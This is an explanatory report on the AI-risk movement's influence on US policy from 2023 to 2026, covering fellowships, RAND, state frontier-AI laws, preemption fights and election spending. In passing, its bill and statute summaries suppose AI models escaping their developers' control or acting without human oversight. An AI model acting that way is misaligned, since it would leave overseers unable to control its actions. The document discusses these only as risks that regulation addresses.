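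Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from rules that would restrain AI companies sooner and towards distant dangers. Some also suspected the companies would benefit, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and licensing could keep smaller competitors out. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest.

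Politico returned to the subject that December in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which portrayed effective altruists in Washington as young, mostly white and male, and almost religious in their certainty. A biosecurity researcher, who asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with EA-linked funders, called their arrival "an epic infiltration". Robin Hanson said the money behind AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided", because technologists who disagreed had no comparable organisations.

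Those named disputed this account. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had always run the fellowship independently of Open Philanthropy, and that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Politico that people had also dismissed its pandemic work as speculative before COVID. He said working on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research, and that experts disagreed about the danger from AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist friendly to the movement, thought it deserved credit for building a policy network on AI years before others took an interest.

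Some effective altruists thought part of the criticism was fair. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* wanted a discussion of the funders' strategy of working inside AI companies. The commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore's view that many EA institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development for fear of losing influence.

Nobody disputed which offices the fellows worked in, but there is little evidence that they changed what senators wanted. Congress spent the next year or so writing two nonbinding reports on AI. According to Green-Lowe, who was then lobbying for strict AI laws, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed the danger as unsupported by rigorous evidence. Green-Lowe wanted much stronger reports and had reason to be disappointed. Still, if the fellows had controlled the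 inquiry as critics feared, the reports would probably have discussed catastrophic risk at greater length.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The network seems to have had more effect on the White House, which could act without Congress. After leaving the administration in 2022, Matheny became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. It gave another $2.5 million in 2024, partly for a technology policy training programme. Open Philanthropy explained in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* that Matheny's record in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it.

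President Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to report safety tests and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety standards. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for section 4.

Much of the public case that RAND was influential comes from a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), in which its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, demanded RAND's records. Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had told colleagues at an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

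RAND described its involvement more modestly. A spokesman said it does research and shares the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). In another statement, reprinted in George Magazine's *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, RAND said Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but acknowledged that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it.

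Both accounts could be true, since RAND's staff could have drafted passages without Matheny's involvement. The six matching recommendations, the reported drafts and Matheny's own remark together make it likely that RAND helped shape section 4. The matching recommendations alone are weaker evidence, because officials and RAND researchers could have taken the same ideas from a wider discussion. Cruz also called the order a plan to control speech, but that does not follow from a duty to report safety tests.

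A RAND paper published in April 2024 warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider a more permanent measure. Congress passed no such law, so the reporting requirement ended with the order in January 2025. The White House AI plan published that July relied heavily on ideas from the technology investors who had supported Trump's campaign, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s new AI plan leans heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas*.

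Some of the work continued after the order ended. The Commerce Department kept the NIST unit that tests advanced models but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of Biden's senior AI advisers moved to universities and think tanks, and a few joined the industry, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*.

The network also kept its access to Republicans. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

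### Industry lobbyists gain the upper hand

In 2024 Politico reported that the balance in Washington had shifted, with IBM and Meta leading a loosely coordinated campaign against strict AI rules. The chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch had joined them. They argued that advanced AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that heavy regulation would help China catch up.

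Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He told Politico that requiring licences for the most advanced models was "the wrong path", and that his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers. Politico also cited the task force's other leader, the Democrat Ted Lieu, who had described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023. A year later Lieu said fear was not enough to justify a law, and that he needed to know what specific harm it would prevent.

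The campaign probably explains only part of this change. Lieu was already doubtful in November 2023, when a researcher from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, urged him to restrict the release of AI models that anyone can download. He told the reporter for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that he was unsure whether such extreme threats were real, and wondered why few of these groups asked him to deal with biased facial recognition.

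They also had much less money for lobbying than the big technology companies. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, though that covered many subjects besides AI. Meta spent $24 million in 2024. The Center for AI Policy, which Green-Lowe ran, reported spending $483,720 on lobbying between late 2023 and early 2025, according to Legis1. That is about a fiftieth of what Meta spent in 2024 alone.

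Industry spending has continued to grow. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Personal access to the president also matters. In May 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, helped persuade Trump to back off an executive order on AI (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

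### The Center for AI Policy

Think tanks and fellowships could inform officials, but as charities they could do little direct lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, wanted to ask Congress openly for laws against catastrophic risk. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, was a former product safety lawyer and longtime effective altruist. He chose Congress because it could overrule large companies and rarely repealed its own laws.

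Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. Most of them left soon after it made its first professional hires that winter. It had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year and reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. By then its lobbying team included former aides to a Republican and a Democratic House member. The full staff cost about $1.6 million a year, less than a seventh of what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023.

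The centre published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to pay for independent safety audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. Large data centres would have to know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The bill would also have given the government emergency powers over a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

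Under the bill, companies that contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, so a developer could not avoid it by passing risky work to a partner with no money. Groups of people who had together lost at least $1 billion could sue. In April 2025 the centre rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, shifting some of the work from government regulators to private auditors.

The centre did not ask for a ban or pause on developing superintelligent AI. Green-Lowe wrote that staffers responded to that idea with "blank stares", while proposals for mandatory audits brought invitations to return and meet more senior people. The centre also organised briefings on subjects that already interested congressional offices, such as AI in music or education, to meet new staffers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI, and Representative Bill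 Foster attended for half an hour.

In May 2025 Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in the press. Over about two years, that many meetings would have been enough to see roughly 50 offices every quarter. Green-Lowe also claimed several results:

- Three congressional offices accepted the centre's edits to their AI bills, for example to strengthen a safety office. Green-Lowe did not name them, citing Washington etiquette, and none of the bills passed.
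- The centre endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to help laboratories check who was ordering synthetic DNA.
- Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom the centre had endorsed, wrote to AI companies about their voluntary safety commitments in language similar to its candidate questionnaire.
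- Several offices asked for proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the centre submitted fifteen.

These claims suggest that congressional staff took the centre seriously, which is unusual for such a young group, but they don't show that it changed the law. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress for the failure of the bills, and expected the relationships to matter most after an AI disaster, when legislators would want a plan quickly. That theory is plausible, but the centre had to be able to wait several years, and it depended on annual grants.

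The Center for AI Policy ran short of money in 2025. Donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call in 2024, but the main funders of AI safety declined to support the centre the following year. Some had heard bad things about it, and others doubted that political work was effective. In May, with about $150,000 left, Green-Lowe appealed to readers of the EA Forum. In June the centre stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve to review important bills confidentially and support a volunteer network. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000 in total.

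### The groups that remain

Several other advocacy groups still work in Washington, and most of them ask for less than the Center for AI Policy did. Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team of these in 2025. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who runs an addiction treatment company, helped found it and at first funded it alone, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. It later also received money from Open Philanthropy. The group covers both present and catastrophic harms, so that an office with almost any question about AI has a reason to call.

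Other groups are more specialised. The AI Policy Network, led by a former Defense Department official, has lobbied Congress since early 2024 on the national security risks of superintelligent AI. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety concentrates on keeping advanced chips from those who might misuse them. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, works in Congress and the states, and the Future of Life Institute has its own lobbying branch. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that started with EA-linked money, researches how to make the most advanced models safer.

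PauseAI US makes the most demanding proposal, a global treaty against building superintelligent AI until people know how to control it. In 2025 it had more than 15 local groups and had held over 100 meetings with state and federal policymakers. Public First Action has far more money than the Center for AI Policy ever did. Anthropic gave it $40 million, which would have paid for the centre's whole staff for 25 years.

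## State AI laws, federal preemption and the case that the influence is already lasting

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, but California and New York each have. Both laws make the largest AI developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes and report dangerous incidents to the state. AI-risk groups sponsored the California bill, and every attempt in Washington to override the two laws has failed so far. On this evidence, the advocates already have lasting influence, since they changed the law within two years of their first big bill and have not lost those changes.

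### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, the groups that sponsor a bill usually propose it, help draft it and lobby for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (a youth organisation now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill.

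SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and add safeguards, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. The state attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

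Wiener had already weakened the bill that August to get it through the Assembly. He dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to the authorities, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The standard developers had to meet in preventing catastrophe changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* judged that this probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, since courts have applied the idea of reasonable care for centuries. Another amendment made the bill more open by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols, since there would be no regulator to receive them.

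Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

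SB 1047's focus on the largest models probably wasn't the decisive objection. The bill Newsom signed a year later also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it put most of its duties on even fewer companies. It differed from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of them.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener turned them into a new bill, SB 53, which required companies to disclose what they were doing about catastrophic risk but set no standard for those efforts. He ended one announcement of the changes with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, an AI-risk group. Anthropic and some labour groups supported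 the bill.

SB 53 began as a much weaker bill than SB 1047, and it lost more on the way. The version before the Assembly committee in July, described in the committee's *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. By September, according to the committee's later analysis, legislators had made these cuts to answer the bill's opponents:

- They removed the audits.
- They raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
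- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took contractors out of the protections for whistleblowers.
- They let companies keep their risk assessments of models used only inside the company from the public, and send the state confidential summaries.
- They barred cities and counties from making their own rules for these models.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the country's first law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

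The law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without real human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A developer may change its framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them. The maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large.

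### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill started out stricter. The March 2025 draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required annual independent audits, protected whistleblowers, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 5% of what the company had spent on computing to train all its most advanced models, and later violations up to 15%.

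The bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave up the audits and the whistleblower section before the legislature passed it in June. Bores's office thought existing labour law already protected most of these whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill that passed kept the ban on unsafe releases and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

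Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Hochul used this power to demand a near-total rewrite. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her opening offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors refused at first but then won back several stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, even if they only have good reason to believe one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies, receives the reports and can write further reporting rules. The attorney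 general enforces the law in court.

The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and a plan to cover companies based on their spending on computing, which would have reached some Chinese developers and start-ups with large investors but little revenue. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

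| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after amendment (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
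| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Whistleblower rules for AI developers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### How much the laws change

A sceptic can point out that the companies lost little. New York legislators wrote in the final text that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Neither state can block a model's release on the grounds that it is too dangerous, the central power in SB 1047 and in both early versions of the RAISE Act.

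Still, the laws turn voluntary promises into legal obligations. A company could once quietly drop its safety framework when a rival got ahead. Now it has to publish and explain the change, and the attorney general can sue it for ignoring the framework. The laws also give officials information they didn't have before, including regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally but have not released.

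The advocates' better argument is that each law has become the starting point for the next. When Hochul signed New York's law, Bores said the state had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", according to Route Fifty. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill that built on the California and New York laws and added the independent audits that both states had dropped. It passed almost unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described a June 2026 federal draft that also covered safety disclosures, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification. Legislators in both parties now work from a list of measures that AI-risk groups had been promoting since 2024.

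### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House put the moratorium in that summer's tax and spending bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety, was a pivotal vote. Senator Ted Cruz offered her a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children, and she briefly accepted. More than a hundred people from child-safety groups signed an appeal urging her to refuse. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with roots in effective altruism, analysed the wording and found that the exceptions would not protect the laws she cared about.

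Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea, because the moratorium was going to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were seeking votes for similar language by November. They tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again.

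President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a group of Justice Department lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws he considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, opposed each move, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

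Federal pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its 2024 AI law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. But the original law mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. California and New York kept their laws on catastrophic risk, and state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans.

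The most serious threat now comes from a bipartisan House bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft would have suspended state rules on AI developers for three years. The draft could have overridden three state laws on the most advanced models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In return, it would create federal powers, including emergency orders to restrict a model and fines of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). In November, Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed amending it to keep stricter state laws in force.

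As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

### Federal action on the most advanced models

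The federal government also began to intervene in the release of AI models in 2026. In May, technology executives helped talk Trump out of an executive order on AI. In June he signed one asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis published by Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice.

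AI-risk advocates can claim some credit for the idea of early access. In 2024, Biden's AI Safety Institute made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and the institute survived under a new name. But the Trump administration was hostile to the movement, and its change of course was more likely a response to the new models' capabilities than to anything the advocates said.

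The move against Anthropic is even harder to count as a success for them, because it hit the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism and the government reversed it within three weeks. LawAI concluded that Congress should deal with the national security risks openly and by statute. Like Biden's order, these measures could end with a change of president, or sooner.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has a clearer connection to the advocates. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the technology. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence since October 2025, and Green-Lowe had got blank stares when he raised the idea with congressional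 staff. Rapid progress in AI must also have made the danger easier to believe. The bill has not passed, and its sponsors come from the left of the Democratic caucus. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. So the advocates had the most influence on a bill that is far from becoming law, and their influence was least visible in the federal measures that took effect.

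### Who won the preemption fights

Even if the state laws last, AI-risk groups may not be the ones who saved them. The 2025 moratorium threatened almost every kind of state AI law, so it united people who agreed on little else. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, along with child-safety groups, unions and musicians. Most of them would have fought just as hard if nobody had worried about superintelligence. Blackburn changed her mind because of concerns about children. LawAI's analysis came at the right moment and may have helped to persuade her, but she acted on it because groups she already trusted were asking her to oppose the moratorium.

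The objection is convincing about the moratorium but much less so about the laws themselves. AI-risk advocates led in writing these laws, although they played a smaller role in defending them. Two of the three sponsors of both SB 1047 and SB 53 were AI-risk groups, and child-safety groups had no obvious reason to ask for rules about biological weapons or models escaping human control.

That division of labour leaves the laws vulnerable, because an opponent can try to win over the larger groups with concessions. The FRONTIER Act would block new state rules in the three areas where AI-risk groups have concentrated their work, but leave alone state protections for minors, general consumer law and rules for businesses that use AI. The White House has likewise said it won't target state laws protecting children and consumers. If the larger groups get everything they need, AI-risk advocates may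 have to defend the remaining laws alone.

So far that has not happened. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the June draft, even though it mainly targeted laws on AI developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Trahan's later proposal to protect stricter state laws suggests the coalition still has some power over the details.

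### The four measures

The advocates' record of keeping laws in force is good but very short. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's first public summary of safety incidents is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later, so there is little evidence about enforcement. Newsom, who signed SB 53, also finishes his last term in January 2027, so the law has not yet been through a change of governor.

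The state-level organisations have lasted better than many of their counterparts in Washington. Encode and Economic Security California Action lost in 2024 but won the following year, while the Center for AI Policy ran out of money. This may be partly because state campaigns produced a law soon enough to show donors. Neither group's success shows how it would fare without its main funders.

Wiener is the clearest example of a champion who has moved up. He won a seat in Congress in November, and Bores also ran for one in 2026. But winning takes Wiener out of the legislature where he wrote both California bills, and as a new member of the House he will have far less control over what passes.

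Access to both parties is the most uneven of the four. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, co-sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Senate, and Republicans in Illinois voted for audits. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte, who had opposed licensing advanced models in 2024, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. But Democrats control all three state governments, and the Republican White House has spent a year trying to stop states from passing such laws.

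## Campaign spending in the 2026 elections

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote the New York and California laws on advanced AI, both ran for Congress in 2026. Bores lost his primary in June despite about $19 million of outside support, and Wiener won in November. Across the 2026 elections, super PACs that wanted stricter rules on AI had reported spending $44.4 million by early November, and those that wanted lighter rules had reported $27.9 million, according to Gage.

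### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group wants a single federal law that overrides state rules, and argues that heavy regulation protects the largest companies and helps China. By April 2026, the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

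The founders of Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's super PAC, which built up a huge reserve, punished a few critics and rewarded friends in both parties. Leading the Future therefore has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Their ads rarely had a consistent message. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA". An ad in Texas called Chris Gober, a Republican backed by American Mission, a "MAGA warrior".

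Public First began a few months later, to oppose Leading the Future and build support in both parties for binding rules. Two former members of Congress lead its partisan arms, Brad Carson for the Democrats and Chris Stewart for the Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $40 million went to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not pay for election work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network, and some of the company's researchers gave to its super PACs. Anthropic's gift still helped the network's election work indirectly, because it paid for advocacy that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

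Some of those other donors are anonymous. Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency. In July 2026, a tracker run by Citation Needed, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, showed that the network's three PACs had spent $20.8 million but disclosed only $9.2 million in receipts. Timing may explain part of that gap, since PACs must report large election advertisements within a day or two but can report their donors much later.

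Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together belong to the populist faction, and their backers are not effective altruists. Guardrails gets its money from AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group's super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by October. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups mostly attack candidates rather than support them. They want politicians to conclude that accepting the AI industry's money or siding with it loses elections.

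Two smaller super PACs worked alongside Public First. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, funded You Can Push Back. Dream NYC began with $50,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, and later raised money from staff at OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

### Quiet fundraising for Bores

Bores was a computer engineer before he entered the New York State Assembly. He quit the data company Palantir during Trump's first term, citing the company's work on immigration enforcement. On 20 October 2025 he announced that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the Democratic primary would in practice choose his successor.

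Eric Neyman appealed for donations the same day in a LessWrong post, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). He asked readers to donate through a special link so that Bores would know the money came from people who cared about AI safety. He also warned them that political donations are public and could affect their careers. His best guess was that each $85,000 donated that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Michael Dickens checked the calculation in *Epistemic spot check* on the EA Forum, and another reader used betting markets to estimate a figure closer to $120,000. Bores raised about $1.2 million almost immediately, more than Flynn's campaign raised in total.

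Much of the organising happened in private, partly because rival campaigns could work against a plan they knew about. Volunteers circulated documents that made the case for a candidate, then wrote individually to thousands of people they could reach through friends and colleagues. Over the following year they persuaded hundreds to give. Some donors who had also given to Flynn felt better about Bores, who had got a law passed against strong opposition, whereas Flynn's main credential had been that he belonged to the movement. But private fundraising makes it awkward to criticise a candidate, a complaint readers had made about the Flynn appeal in 2022. One rationalist proposed that independent evaluators research candidates privately during a campaign and publish their findings afterwards.

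Federal filings show how much of this money came from employees of a few organizations. Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 to federal candidates by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Bores received $186,000 of it and Wiener more than $110,000. The median gift was $3,500, the legal limit for one election. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, gave Bores another $95,190, according to Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving*. Employees of two AI safety groups, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, also contributed. These sums are small compared with a super PAC's budget, but the candidates could decide how to spend them.

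### The fight over New York's 12th district

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores its top target. It had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads by April and more than $8 million by the primary.

In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman argued that Bores would probably lose anyway, and that Leading the Future was running ads against him to take credit for the loss and frighten other politicians. Contacts in Washington told Neyman that advisers were already warning members of Congress against taking strong positions on AI safety. Yet the attacks also got Bores national press coverage that few first-time candidates for Congress receive, and he began to talk about AI constantly. Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, and gave Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, a 55% chance.

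Donations had become less useful. Neyman now guessed that $3,500 would buy about five votes and raise Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the effect he had estimated in October. Early donations had also shown that the campaign was strong, and outside groups were now buying so much advertising that a little more hardly mattered. He recommended that anyone who valued their time at less than $100 an hour volunteer instead, ideally by talking to friends who lived in the district.

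Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million supporting Bores. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Larsen pledged $3.5 million. Even in this race, which mattered most to AI-risk advocates, their allies used the populists' arguments to win over voters. Ads from Larsen's super PAC blamed AI for noisy data centres that drained the water supply and for the loss of "millions of jobs", rather than dwelling on catastrophe, as Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics* reported.

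Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) also counts the other super PACs on Bores's side, for a total of $19 million supporting him and $8 million opposing him.

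Neither figure includes the money spent supporting Lasher. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. Including that money, outsiders spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores, almost as much as Bores's supporters spent. Lasher also had Nadler's endorsement and the support of most of the local party establishment.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. In his victory speech Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He also promised to pursue much the same AI regulation that Bores had proposed.

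### Competing explanations for the loss

Leading the Future could present the result as a warning to other legislators, as Neyman had predicted. A politician who knew only that Bores wrote an AI law, faced $8 million in attacks and lost might well avoid the subject. The warning is less frightening to those who know that the winner also supports AI regulation.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thought both sides had failed. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to claim it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, but couldn't. He also doubted that voters cared much about the subject. A survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

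Public First's support may also have done Bores some harm. Transformer reported before the vote that his rivals used it to accuse him of serving billionaires. That weakened what should have been his best argument, that technology billionaires were trying to buy the seat.

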